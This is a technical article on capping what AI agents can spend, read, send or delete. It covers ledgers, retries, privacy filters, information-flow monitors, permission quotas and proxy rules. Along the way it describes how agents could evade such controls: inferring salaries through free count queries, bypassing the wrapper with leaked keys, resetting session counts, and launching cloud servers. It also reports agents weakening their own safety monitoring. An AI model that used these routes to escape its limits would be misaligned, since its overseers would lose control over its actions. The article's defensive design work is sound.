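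The system must also save the quarantine entry before it sends the request. If it crashes between these two steps, some budget is stuck for an action that never began. If the steps were reversed, a crash could leave a payment with no ledger entry.

Zhu and Wang prove from these rules that total exposure never exceeds the budget, despite any crashes, delays or repeated messages. They also checked small cases exhaustively and tested a working prototype by crashing it. But the proof covers an abstract design, so a company that uses the design still has to show that each part of its own program matches it. The proof also assumes that the payment service cooperates. If a service sends receipts but can't rule out a late payment, the budget for a lost request may never become available again. If the only report comes from the agent itself, the accounts will add up but won't limit real spending.

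### What the caution costs

Suppose the shop's assistant books a courier for up to 300 dollars, out of a budget of 500, and the reply is lost. The assistant can now spend only 200 dollars until somebody finds out what happened. If the courier company never answers, an administrator can forfeit the 300 dollars. In Zhu and Wang's design this is final, and the money isn't released even if evidence later shows that the courier charged nothing. A person could raise the cap the next day, but that would be a new decision about how much to risk.

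Lost contact also limits how agents can share what remains of a budget. Suppose two workers share one last action and the connection between them fails. If only one of them needs the action, it should be able to go ahead. But if both need it, each has the same information as if it were the only one, so both go ahead and exceed the budget. Zhu and Wang use this to prove that no system can let either worker take the action on its own while disconnected and also guarantee that the total stays within budget. The system has to assign the action to one of them beforehand, or make them wait until the connection is back.

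This is the same trade-off as with Khan's split budget. Fixed shares let each agent keep working independently, but an idle agent holds money that another needs.

### Asking again

An agent often repeats its request when it gets no reply. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, and made the outcome of each one unclear. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the model requested an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% when the confirmation had been lost and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Every run included an unclear outcome, so these figures don't describe ordinary use, but they show that a wrapper has to allow for repeated requests.

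A common defence is a single-use token, a code that authorises one action and then expires. Xu and colleagues explain why it isn't enough. Suppose a user approves a transfer of 500 dollars. The system issues a token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again. Because the old token is used up, the system issues a new one, and another 500 dollars leave the account. The user approved one transfer but the system made two, even though each token was used only once.

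Their system, CapLease, counts uses of the approval itself. It keeps a permanent record of what the user approved and how often the agent may do it, so that a repeated request leads back to the same record. Each permitted use then passes through three states:

1. **Issued:** the agent may use the approval.
2. **Prepared:** the system has admitted the action and given it an *idempotency key*, an identifier by which the receiving service can recognise a repeat.
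3. **Committed:** the service has confirmed the action.

After a crash, CapLease resumes from the prepared state and sends the same key again. A service that honours the key returns its earlier answer without paying twice. In 12,000 test schedules, Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the system at twelve points and found no duplicate action. When they replaced the service with one that ignored the key, duplicates appeared. CapLease can limit how many actions it admits, but it relies on the service to ensure that each one happens only once.

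An ordinary server table with the same records and steps prevented duplicates just as well. The protection therefore comes from the permanent record, and the token's format makes no difference.

If the ledger makes a separate reservation for every attempt, total spending stays within the cap even if the service pays each time, but a customer who was owed 40 dollars may receive 80. If all attempts share one reservation, the cap holds only if the service recognises repeats. A shop that wants to limit both total spending and duplicate payments should let attempts share a reservation only when the service honours the idempotency key, and otherwise make a new one for each attempt.

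Repeated requests are harder to recognise when a model writes them, because it may word the same action differently the second time. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, 13.9% of the repeats were initially mistaken for new actions. Rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%.

### Four ways to resume a refund

*Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) studies the case where a service has paid a refund, the confirmation has been lost, and a replacement worker has to decide what to do. The person who started the refund may also have lost permission to make payments. The paper compares four policies in 42 scripted situations, using payment services that differed in whether they detected repeated requests and whether they allowed queries about earlier payments.

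| Policy | Passed, out of 42 | Completed | Correctly refused | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with a new key | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Check permission, then send again with a new key | 36 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Send again with the same key | 31 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Look up the earlier payment and never resend | 42 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

Resending refunds with a new key produced 27 reported successes, but in 12 of them the customer had been paid more than once. Checking permission halved the duplicates to six. The rest remained because a person who still has permission can also pay twice. Reusing the same key failed in nine cases where the service didn't recognise repeats or had stopped remembering the key. In the two other failures, the worker resent the refund after the person had lost permission. Marla and Bhatnagar count that as an error but note that some systems allow it.

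The lookup policy passed in every case, partly because it left six cases open and kept their money reserved. In three of these, the service couldn't provide the missing information. In the other three, the original request was still on its way when the worker checked, so the service had no payment on record. A worker that took this as proof of failure would have repeated the mistake in Zhu and Wang's example.

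Saving the service's response as soon as it arrived also helped. If the worker had stored the confirmation before the crash, its replacement could finish the accounts without sending any queries, even when the service didn't support them.

Marla and Bhatnagar wrote the policies, the simulated payment service and the scoring program, and the tests involved no language model. They chose the 42 situations to include problems, so 30 out of 42 isn't the success rate to expect in practice. The results were the same on LangGraph and Temporal, two widely used systems for running long tasks. This is expected because the same policy code ran on both.

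### Charging for failed attempts

The simplest policy is never to return budget after a failure. Agenra, the monitor that counts how often an agent uses each permission, still counts the use when a tool fails, and Khan's library keeps the whole reservation when a call fails. This policy needs no receipts, fences or help from the service. A payment that goes through late can't break the cap, because its budget was never released.

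It also stops an agent that fails repeatedly. If each failed model call costs a cent but the wrapper records failures as free, an agent stuck in a loop could run up an unlimited bill while its ledger shows no spending. This is a realistic risk, since retry loops were the largest group in Khan's catalogue.

Without refunds, every failed attempt uses up budget, even if nothing happened. If a fifth of attempts fail, a quota of 100 yields about 80 successes. That is acceptable for model calls that cost a few cents, because investigating each failure would cost more than the refund is worth. For a 300-dollar courier booking, it makes sense to keep the money reserved and have somebody ask the courier company what happened.

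The wrapper can return the money immediately if the action definitely never started, for example because the wrapper's own code rejected the address before sending anything. A refusal from outside the wrapper is weaker evidence that the money won't be spent, because merchants can sometimes collect a card payment even after it is declined.

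## Data access and action counts as budgets

Nothing in the ledger's proof depends on money. The totals $S$ and $R$ are whole numbers, so the shop could count customer records, emails or deleted files instead of dollars, and the sum of the charges would still stay within the cap. But the shop really wants to limit the combined effect of everything the assistant does. If $V(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is the combined effect of $n$ actions and $c_i$ is the charge for each, a cap on charges limits the effect only if

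$$V(a_1, \dots, a_n) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

For payments, the amount deducted from the budget equals the amount spent. For records, the deduction may exceed the number of records seen, which is safe. For example, an assistant that reads the same record twice uses two units of its budget but has seen only one record. For information, the deduction can be too small, because answers can reveal more together than they do separately. The average salary of ten people doesn't reveal anyone's salary, and neither does the average for nine of them. But ten times the first average minus nine times the second is the tenth person's salary.

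A model also can't return a record it has read, whereas settlement returns unspent dollars to the budget. A cap that renews daily is weaker for data than for money, because answers from one day are still useful the next.

### Seventeen questions

Suppose the shop offers store credit, and its database holds each applicant's salary as a whole number of dollars from 0 to 131,071. The wrapper lets the assistant read at most 100 customer records. It also allows counts, which return no records and therefore cost nothing. The assistant asks how many customers have the number 1182 and a salary of at least 65,536 dollars. The answer is 0 or 1, and either one rules out half the range. If the salary is 52,300 dollars, the questions go like this:

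| Question | Salary of at least | Count | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,536 | 0 | 0 to 65,535 |
| 2 | 32,768 | 1 | 32,768 to 65,535 |
| 3 | 49,152 | 1 | 49,152 to 65,535 |
| 4 | 57,344 | 0 | 49,152 to 57,343 |

Since $2^{17} = 131{,}072$, 17 questions always narrow the possibilities to exactly one salary. The assistant can repeat this for each of the shop's customers. For 10,000 customers, this takes 170,000 questions, and the record counter stays at zero.

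Banning counts about a single customer doesn't help much. The assistant can ask how many customers earn at least 65,536 dollars, then how many customers other than number 1182 do, and subtract. Finding the customer's income this way takes 34 questions instead of 17. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a paper on databases that people query in ordinary language, covers this kind of subtraction, along with attacks that shift a query's boundary and compare the results.

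*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for AI agents that analyse company databases. Several queries can together disclose something that none of them reveals alone, and ordinary access control may miss this. It is hard to police such an agent by looking for suspicious patterns, because honest analysis also involves long series of follow-up queries.

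### What a data budget can count

A cap on records read is useful because it limits how many complete records enter the model's input, but it doesn't limit counts and averages.

A cap on bytes does limit information. An answer of $k$ bits can distinguish at most $2^k$ possibilities, and the bits of successive answers add up, so the inequality holds. But a cap large enough for one ordinary email also allows a serious leak. A salary takes 17 bits, and 1,000 bytes contain 8,000 bits, enough for 470 salaries.

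The shop can also limit who receives data. A cap of three recipients stops the assistant from writing to a fourth address, but it could send the whole database to one of the three, and a mailing list with 5,000 readers may count as a single recipient. A limit on recipients works better together with a limit on what each may receive. Zhu and Wang treat a budget as a list of separate amounts, which can include money, paid calls and disclosures to a particular recipient. An agent can't exchange one kind for another unless somebody has separately authorised it. The ledger then needs one invariant for each unit $k$:

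$$S_k + R_k \le B_k.$$

With these units, the shop could allow 20 addresses to go to the courier company and none to anyone else. But these units don't measure how much a set of answers reveals about a particular person. An established method does measure this, and it has a theorem about cumulative loss.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects people in a database by adding random noise to answers. Take two databases that differ in a single record, for example in customer 1182's salary. If the noisy answers from both look almost the same, nobody can learn much about that salary from them. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give the standard definition. A randomised program $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for all databases $x$ and $x'$ that differ in at most one record and every set $A$ of possible answers,

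$$\Pr[M(x) \in A] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(x') \in A].$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the answers don't depend on any one record. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one record can make an answer at most about 10.5% more likely.

For a count, the usual noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The chance of a noise value $z$ is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon |z|}$. Changing one record moves the true count by at most 1, so the noise needed to produce a given answer also moves by at most 1. The chance of that answer therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

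With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average error is 10. That barely matters to a shop counting about 4,000 customers in a salary band, but it almost completely hides whether a true answer is 0 or 1. Someone who considers both equally likely beforehand can guess right at most 52.5% of the time after seeing the noisy answer.

Repeated questions wear this protection down. If the assistant asks the same question 100 times and averages the answers, the error falls from about 10 to about 1. So the losses need a budget, and they add up in a convenient way. Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the answers. The chance of the whole series is the product of the chances of each answer given the earlier ones, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum:

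$$\log \frac{\Pr[a_1, \dots, a_n \mid x]}{\Pr[a_1, \dots, a_n \mid x']} \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\Pr[a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}]}{\Pr[a_i \mid x', a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}]} \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i.$$

This is the inequality that ordinary information failed to satisfy. The combined loss is never more than the sum of the charges.

### A filter that stops the questions

This sum alone does not cap an agent. Rogers and his co-authors observed that, under earlier theorems, an analyst could choose each question based on previous answers but had to fix the number of questions and the $\varepsilon$ for each beforehand. An agent behaves much like their counterexample, a program that keeps asking questions until an answer exceeds some threshold, so nobody knows in advance how many it will ask.

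Their solution is a *privacy filter*, which looks at the charges so far and the charge for the next question, and then either continues or halts. Rogers and colleagues prove that the simplest possible filter is enough. With a total budget of $\varepsilon_g$, it allows question $i$ only if

$$\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_i \le \varepsilon_g.$$

In the proof, an adversary chooses the two databases, every question and every $\varepsilon_i$, and may base each choice on all the answers so far. Whatever it chooses, the charges along any series of answers add up to at most $\varepsilon_g$, so the total privacy loss is also at most $\varepsilon_g$. `reserve` makes the same comparison between total charges and a limit, and its guarantee also holds for any requests in any order.

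The filter has no counterpart to `settle`. An answer may reveal less than its $\varepsilon$ allows, but the difference depends on the data, so a visible refund would itself reveal something about the data. A refusal reveals nothing new about the data because it depends only on the charges, which the assistant already knows.

With a budget of 1 and each question using 0.1 of it, the assistant gets ten noisy answers and the filter blocks the eleventh question. Suppose an observer knows every other record and considers all 131,072 possible salaries equally likely. After the ten answers, no salary is more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as before, so none has a probability above about one in 48,000. Seventeen exact answers would have identified the salary.

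*Cookie Monster* (2024), a design for measuring the effect of online advertising, uses this filter. It gives each device a budget, adds up the epsilons, and halts any query that would exceed the budget.

Researchers have also looked for filters that allow more questions. If one accepts a small probability $\delta$ that the loss exceeds the limit, random losses partly cancel out, and a long series of small charges costs less than its sum. Rogers and his co-authors found that simply applying the existing formula for this to charges chosen along the way isn't valid, and their own replacement was looser. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, closed the gap with a filter that allows another question as long as

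$$\sqrt{2 \log(1/\delta) \sum_i \varepsilon_i^2} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \varepsilon_i^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon_g.$$

For a budget of 1, a $\delta$ of one in a million and a charge of 0.01 per question, this filter allows 349 questions, while the plain sum allows 100. At a charge of 0.1 per question, the filter allows only three and the plain sum allows ten, so the filter helps only when there are many questions with small charges.

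*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter that tracks the full distribution of each question's privacy loss instead of a single number. The filter makes the most of the budget when the charges are fixed beforehand, but an analyst who adapts the charges to earlier answers can sometimes exceed the limit, by a bounded amount that grows slowly with the number of rounds. For a wrapper that needs a proof, the plain sum looks like the best choice unless the shop runs a great many queries, because it is easy to verify and its guarantee is just as strong when the charges are adaptive.

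### Charging the right epsilon

Dafny could prove that the sum of the charges stays within $\varepsilon_g$, since this is the same invariant as the ledger's. It's harder to prove that answering a question loses no more privacy than its stated $\varepsilon$, because an invariant describes one run of a program, while differential privacy compares the answers from two databases. *Formal Verification of Differential Privacy for Interactive Systems* (2011) developed a proof method for this and applied it to a model of PINQ, a working query system.

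An understated $\varepsilon$ lets an agent exceed its cap, just as an understated bill does. Changing one record moves a count by at most 1, but it can move a sum of salaries by 131,071. If the wrapper added the same noise to the sum as to a count, the true privacy loss could be 131,071 times the recorded $\varepsilon$. Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, found a related effect in medical formulas computed from private values such as height. If an agent adds the usual noise to a formula's result, that result can expose the original value more than 100 times as much as the nominal $\varepsilon$ suggests.

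The shop also has to decide whether to limit the privacy loss per order or per customer. The definition covers one record, so a customer with 20 orders in the database may lose up to 20 times as much. Five assistants with a budget of 1 each can pool their answers, so the shop has to set one budget for the whole database rather than one per assistant. If the budget renews every day, the limit after a month is 30, which permits a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, and makes the guarantee worthless. A privacy budget should renew only if old answers no longer matter, for example because the shop has replaced the data.

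### Documents and exact values

Differential privacy doesn't help when the assistant needs the record itself. If it reads customer 1182's file, it sees one text in the first database and a different text in the second. The first text has probability 1 under the first database and 0 under the second, so no finite $\varepsilon$ satisfies the definition. Adding noise isn't an option either, because a courier needs the exact address to make a delivery.

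Some tasks do tolerate approximate personal numbers. Anshumaan and colleagues consider an agent that adds noise to each lab result before sending it to outside medical services. Their definition of privacy is weaker than the one above because it makes nearby values hard to tell apart, but distant ones less so. They tested it against a service that repeatedly requests the same values. When the agent drew fresh noise each time, the average error of the service's best reconstruction fell from 21.8% after one query to 6.2% after 16. When the agent added noise once and reused the result, further queries didn't improve the reconstruction.

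*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) reports the same pattern for business data. In its simulation, 60 firms each asked 16 questions involving the same product's price and cost, with the numbers disguised. An observer recovered more of the numbers as questions accumulated if the disguise changed with every question, but recovery stayed near the level for a single question if the disguise stayed the same throughout.

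A wrapper should therefore store each noisy value and return the same value on later requests, much as a payment service returns its earlier answer when a request repeats an idempotency key. The system by Anshumaan and colleagues also computes any derived value from the stored noisy ones. Further processing can't undo a noisy value's protection, so these derived values use no extra budget, and a service learns nothing more about the true numbers by asking for them. But the system relies on a separate step to find every sensitive value in the text first, and the researchers assume that this step is perfect.

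### Following data instead of counting it

For exact documents, the wrapper can track where the contents go. Tether, the Google DeepMind monitor for agents that run commands, gives every file a label such as Public or Sensitive. It also labels the agent's *context*, the text that the model has read so far. Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with a sensitive inventory file and a public status report:

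1. The agent uploads the report to an outside website, and Tether allows it.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but changes the report's label to Sensitive.
3. The agent runs the same upload command again, and Tether refuses.

A monitor that checked only the command couldn't distinguish the two uploads. Tether still blocks the second one even if the agent first moves the inventory through several temporary files, because every copy inherits the label.

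Labels don't add up the way charges do. When the agent reads a file $r$, its context label $T$ becomes

$$T' = T \sqcup \sigma(r),$$

where $\sigma(r)$ is the file's label and $\sqcup$ picks the stricter of two labels (or, if neither is stricter, the mildest label that covers both). Reading a sensitive file a hundred times has the same effect as reading it once, and copying never dilutes the label. If the agent deletes the file, Tether clears the file's label but not the context's, since the model has still read it.

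To prove properties of action sequences of any length, the researchers describe a bad state, such as secret data in the agent's context, and show by induction that no sequence of allowed actions leads to it. A language model may write the proof, because Lean checks it. They proved seven such properties for the rules in their experiments, including that data labelled Secret reaches only local computers. Tether blocked every attack it could trace using these same rules.

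Suppose the shop's wrapper used labels for the salary questions and marked every answer from the salary table as Sensitive. The assistant could still work out customer 1182's salary, but afterwards it couldn't send anything to an outside address. That would prevent the leak, but it would also block a message telling a customer when their parcel will arrive. Tether has the same problem when a command searches a whole folder. The search opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether must treat the agent as having read them and may block its later work.

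Somebody therefore has to decide when a label may be lowered. In one example from Agenra, the system by Shivakumar and colleagues, a function selects approved fields from a private report and marks the result Public. The monitor can check that a message came from this function, but not that the function removed everything private. A noisy count is a better candidate for a lower label, provided the privacy filter has subtracted its $\varepsilon$ from the budget, because $\varepsilon$ limits what the count reveals about any one customer.

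Labels also miss some indirect leaks. An agent can signal a secret through its choice between two permitted actions, without copying any of its text. Ruling this out would require comparing what the agent does with one secret to what it would have done with another. Tether, like any monitor of this kind, observes only a single run, so it can't make that comparison.

### Permissions that run out

Emails, deletions and bookings are easier to count than information because each one is a separate event. In Agenra, a permission specifies an action, the things it may affect, and a quota. When a call arrives, the Lean program checks the permissions in order and counts the call against the first matching one with any quota left.

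The order of that list matters more than one might expect. Suppose a task requires the agent to delete file A and then file B, once each. An administrator later decides to be generous and widens the first permission to cover both files:

| | First permission | Second permission | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | B, once | A, once | both allowed | second refused |
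| Widened | A or B, once | A, once | B refused | both allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission and the second doesn't cover B, so the legitimate task fails halfway. The agent can also now delete A a second time, say after somebody has restored it, which the original rules prevented. Both versions allow at most two deletions, so a cap on the total holds throughout, even though these permissions, unlike dollars in a budget, aren't interchangeable.

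A more sophisticated program could look for any assignment of calls to permissions that works. That would let the legitimate task through if both deletions arrived in one call, but it would still allow A to be deleted twice. It also wouldn't solve the problem in general. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of either A or B, another allows a single deletion of either A or C, and the agent deletes A first. If the program counts that deletion against the first permission, a later deletion of B fails. If it counts it against the second, a later deletion of C fails. The program has to choose before the next call arrives, so neither choice works in both cases. Shivakumar and his co-authors take this argument from earlier work on digital licences, and it assumes that the program can't reassign a deletion to another permission afterwards.

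They therefore built a check for changes to the rules. It tries to show that the new permissions would allow any action the old ones would have allowed, and that this stays true after each action is deducted from the budgets. If so, every task that worked before still works, whatever its length. They tested the check on 51 changes, including all 24 ways of ordering four permissions. It approved all 21 changes that kept every earlier task working and none of the 30 that broke at least one. They wrote the changes themselves, so the perfect score doesn't mean that the check would recognise every harmless change in practice.

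Approval also doesn't show that a change is safe. Adding another permission to delete A keeps every old task working, but it also lets the agent delete A twice. Administrators need to check separately what a change newly allows.

### One call, a thousand files

A quota of 10 calls is no protection if one call can delete a thousand files. Conversely, an agent that deletes ten files one at a time uses up the quota on ordinary work. A good unit gives the same total however the agent divides the work among calls. For two sets of files $X$ and $Y$ with none in common, the charge should satisfy

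$$c(X \cup Y) = c(X) + c(Y).$$

Counting deleted files does this, and counting calls doesn't.

Agenra counts effects, and each item in a list argument uses one unit, so an email to two recipients uses two, even if both addresses are the same. If the permissions don't cover every item, the program refuses the whole call before the tool runs. These checks depend on an accurate description of each tool. In one test, Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, and the monitor allowed a deletion it never counted. The ledger was still consistent with its own records, as it would be if a bill were false.

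The wrapper can easily count the items in a list, but a command such as "delete everything in this folder" doesn't contain a number. In that case, the wrapper can look up the files, reserve one unit for each, and pass on the explicit list instead of the original command, so that files added in the meantime aren't deleted. For a database, it can run the deletion as a transaction and cancel it if the number of deleted rows exceeds the free budget. Neither method works for an outside service that offers only a "delete all" button, so the wrapper needs a known maximum or has to refuse the command.

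The right unit depends on what the shop is worried about. For the load on a database, processing time is a better unit than calls or returned rows, because the database can stop a query when its time runs out. Calls and rows are inadequate measures of load. Wang and colleagues point out that a few unusual values in a column that links two tables can make a query that joins them need orders of magnitude more processing, and that the model can't predict this.

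### Actions of unequal harm

Even a correct count treats all deletions alike, whether the file is a draft or the only copy of the accounts. The shop could assign points, say 1 for reading an email, 5 for sending one and 50 for deleting a file, and cap the total at 100. The ledger can handle this unchanged, but the proof covers only the points, and the weights are somebody's judgement. A single scale also lets an assistant that has sent no emails use the whole allowance on two deletions. Separate budgets, as in Zhu and Wang's design, prevent unused email allowance from going to deletions. Their suggested units include "risk units", but somebody still has to decide how many an action uses.

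Harm doesn't always add up, either. Deleting a file does little damage if there is a backup, and so does deleting the backup if the file is still there. Deleting both destroys the data. If the shop charges one point for each deletion because it is harmless by itself, the total charge is two points, and the inequality between effects and charges fails just as it did for the two averages. The shop can charge each deletion as if it removed the last copy, which uses up the budget quickly, or write a rule that forbids deleting one copy unless the other exists, which requires checking the files as well as the ledger.

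A count is probably the wrong way to limit the few actions that could do serious damage. Agenra can instead require a person to approve a specific call, including its arguments, for a single use. The program marks the approval as used before the tool runs, and the agent has to ask again if it changes the arguments. The proof guarantees that no such action happens without a matching approval, but not that the person was right to approve it.

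## Keeping every action behind the wrapper, and the deployed code true to the proof

A quota or an approval limits only the calls that reach the wrapper. A token-sale contract leaves no other route to its money, but the shop's assistant works on a computer that stores passwords, runs other programs and connects to the internet. The shop has to find and close the other routes itself.

### Spending that never reaches the wrapper

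On 9 May 2026, an account presenting itself as an AI agent asked the administrators of DN42, a volunteer-run hobby network, to register it so it could index the network. About a day later, its operator shut the agent down because of the cost and reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30. The story comes from *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* by Lan Tian (2026), a network operator. Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, cautions that the details rest on Lan Tian's account and the agent operator's statements, because the public can't read the original messages.

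When an agent with cloud credentials starts a server, the request costs almost nothing, but unlike a refund, the server keeps adding to the bill every hour until somebody stops it. A wrapper that counts only model calls or refunds would miss these charges. InfoQ (2026) reports one practitioner's advice to block expensive types of server for the whole account, so that an agent can launch only small ones. That limits the price of each server, but not how many the agent starts or how long they run. A thousand servers at 10 cents an hour cost 2,400 dollars a day. For a firm cap, the shop also needs a maximum number of servers and a fixed shutdown time for each.

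Charges can also arrive through a billing channel that nobody monitors. The Register's *Bedrock and a hard place* describes a customer whom AWS charged $30,141 for using Claude models, without any warning from its Cost Anomaly Detection service. AWS bills for those models through its Marketplace, which the service doesn't cover, and about $8,000 in credits had hidden the earlier charges. A shop that wants to cap all of an agent's spending has to list every company and billing channel that can charge it for the agent's actions.

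Agents that can run shell commands have even more ways around the wrapper, because they can use any password they can read and contact any service their computer can reach. One remedy is a more restricted scripting language. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a system whose scripts have no built-in access to the computer. They can act only through a fixed set of operations, and the system checks each operation against written rules. Tether instead lets the agent run ordinary commands and traces their effects. The restricted language makes complete mediation easier to establish, because scripts can act only through the listed operations, but this holds only if the agent can't run programs in any other way.

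The agent also mustn't be able to change the wrapper's settings. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described cases where its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

### Purchases that come with new access

Even a purchase within the budget can give an agent a way around the wrapper. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a task that may spend 20 dollars on one isolated server with read-only access. The price, order and delivery receipt are all correct, but the server comes with a login with administrator rights and access to outside networks. The ledger correctly records 20 dollars, but the agent can now do things that no budget covers.

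They prove that checking the transaction can't prevent this. Suppose two purchases have identical records, but one returns a read-only login and the other an administrator's. A monitor that checks only the records has to treat both purchases alike, so it either admits the dangerous login or blocks the harmless one.

A price limit also wouldn't stop an agent from signing up for four free workers under four names when its task allows only one. An agent might also cancel a purchase and get its money back while the login keeps working. The refund would be correct in the shop's ledger, but the agent would still have what it bought.

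Zhu and Wang therefore separate delivery from use. A program called a *broker* receives whatever the provider sends and keeps it out of the agent's reach. The broker uses the provider's records to find out what the new resource can do, then checks whether this, combined with everything the agent has already acquired, stays within the limits for the whole task. If the resource is acceptable, the agent gets a reference through which it can request actions, but never the password. If the records are missing or ambiguous, the agent gets nothing. In tests on event sequences the researchers had labelled in advance, this procedure accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones.

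Their proof still assumes complete mediation, meaning that every acquisition and every later use has to go through the broker. They also exclude services whose passwords can't be kept from the agent. The shop can avoid most of the problem by never letting the assistant buy anything that can act for it, such as a server, an account or another agent; a courier booking gives the assistant no new powers.

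### In the agent's program or in front of it

Khan's Rust library enforces the cap inside the agent's own program, which protects well against programmers' mistakes but poorly against the agent. The compiler rejects copied budgets and allows only approved parts of the program to create a budget, so a helper can't make itself a new one. But the program also holds the key to the model provider's service. Any code that calls the service without using the library escapes the cap, and so does an agent that can run commands on the same computer and read the key. Anyone who can edit the program, possibly including the agent, can also change the limit.

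A *proxy* is a separate program, ideally on another computer, that holds the keys and forwards the calls it approves. AgentCore Gateway, AWS's proxy for agents, can handle calls to tools, models and other agents. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an agent can't bypass the Gateway's rules because they run outside the agent's code.

But the same post explains that the rules apply only to calls that go through the Gateway. An agent with a provider's key and an open internet connection can call the provider directly, so the shop has to keep the keys in the proxy and block the agent's other outgoing connections. The agent then can't change the limit, though the shop's administrators still can.

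### Rules that remember earlier calls

Administrators write the Gateway's rules in Cedar, AWS's language for deciding who may do what. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes Cedar as "stateless by design". The same request with the same supporting data always gets the same answer, so Cedar can't enforce a cumulative cap by itself. For example, if the assistant sends identical requests for 40-dollar refunds under a 500-dollar cap, the first twelve should go through, for a total of 480 dollars, but the thirteenth should be refused because it would bring the total to 520. A rule based only on the request would give all thirteen the same answer.

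The shop's software can include the current total with each request, and a Cedar rule can compare that total with the cap. But then the software does the counting, and its total may be out of date when requests overlap, so it's safer to leave the comparison to the ledger.

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions about earlier events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the interpreter searches the record of earlier calls, puts the result into a field of the current request, and lets Cedar decide as usual. A condition can depend on whether something happened within a period, how often it happened, how many different values appeared, or the total of some amount.

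An agent can exceed the cap if the rule adds up completed transfers instead of requested ones. Suppose the cap is 5,000 dollars and an agent requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once. A rule that sums completed transfers approves all three, because none has finished and the total is still zero. A rule that sums requests refuses the third, because it would bring the total to 6,000. Summing completed transfers repeats the mistake of checking costs after each call, while summing requests works like a reservation. AWS handles only one authorisation at a time per session, but that doesn't prevent the overspend, because all three decisions can come before any transfer finishes.

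In another AWS example, a banking agent may trade at most 60,000 dollars' worth of securities per session. As printed, however, the rule adds up a cost field from requests for market prices, so trades never raise the total. Even a perfectly verified rule engine would apply this faulty rule as written. The AWS post's table of expected results would make a good test, since trades of 15,000 and 22,000 dollars should pass and a subsequent trade of 30,000 should fail.

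Tests matter more for Dogwood's conditions about earlier events than for Cedar rules. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announces tools for verifying how a set of Cedar rules behaves, but InfoQ reports that such automated analysis doesn't support conditions of this kind.

The history also covers only one session. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier and that a new session starts a new count. With a limit of 60,000 dollars per session, an agent can trade 600,000 dollars across ten sessions. The shop's own code, not the agent, must therefore choose the identifier. No condition can cover more than the last 24 hours. Changing the rules ends all open sessions, and the next session starts with an empty history. If an administrator lowers the limit to 40,000 dollars after an agent has traded 50,000, the agent can trade another 40,000, for a total of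 90,000.

AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* describes another kind of limit, a quota tied to the caller's verified identity rather than to a session. But AWS's *Rate limit metrics* shows that these quotas cover seconds or minutes, and that the gateway records actual token use only after the model responds, so usage can temporarily exceed the limit. A monthly cap across all of an agent's sessions still requires a separate ledger.

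Anyone who runs Dogwood outside AWS's service also needs a reliable record of events. According to InfoQ, this requires trusted timestamps, authenticated events, permanent storage and strict separation between customers. InfoQ also notes that the interpreter in the original release was only for testing. AWS has since introduced a local engine for Dogwood and an agent sandbox that uses it.

### A limit where the money is

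The shop can also have the company that makes its payments enforce the limit. Fireblocks, which manages digital money for businesses, describes this setup for agents that pay through x402. The agent never holds the private key that authorises payments, and its own code has no spending limit. It asks Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks applies the shop's rules. These can limit single payments, hourly or daily totals and recipients, and can require a person's approval for large amounts. The rules still apply if an attacker takes over the agent's computer. Fireblocks recommends requiring two people to approve any rule change.

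The balance in the agent's account also limits its spending. If the shop deposits 100 dollars and adds 50 a day, the agent can't spend more than $100 + 50n$ dollars in $n$ days, even if the rules contain a mistake. The prepaid card described earlier could fall below zero, but a standard token contract rejects any transfer larger than the balance.

A smart-contract wallet goes one step further and moves the rule itself into the contract that controls the money. The owner grants the agent an *allowance*:

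```
grant(b):
  if caller is not the owner:            refuse
  allowance := b

spend(to, x):
  if caller is not the agent:            refuse
  if x < 0 or x > allowance:             refuse
  allowance := allowance - x
  pay x to the recipient
```

If $B$ is the amount granted, $A$ the remaining allowance and $P$ the total that the agent has paid out since the grant, the invariant is

$$A + P = B, \qquad A \ge 0.$$

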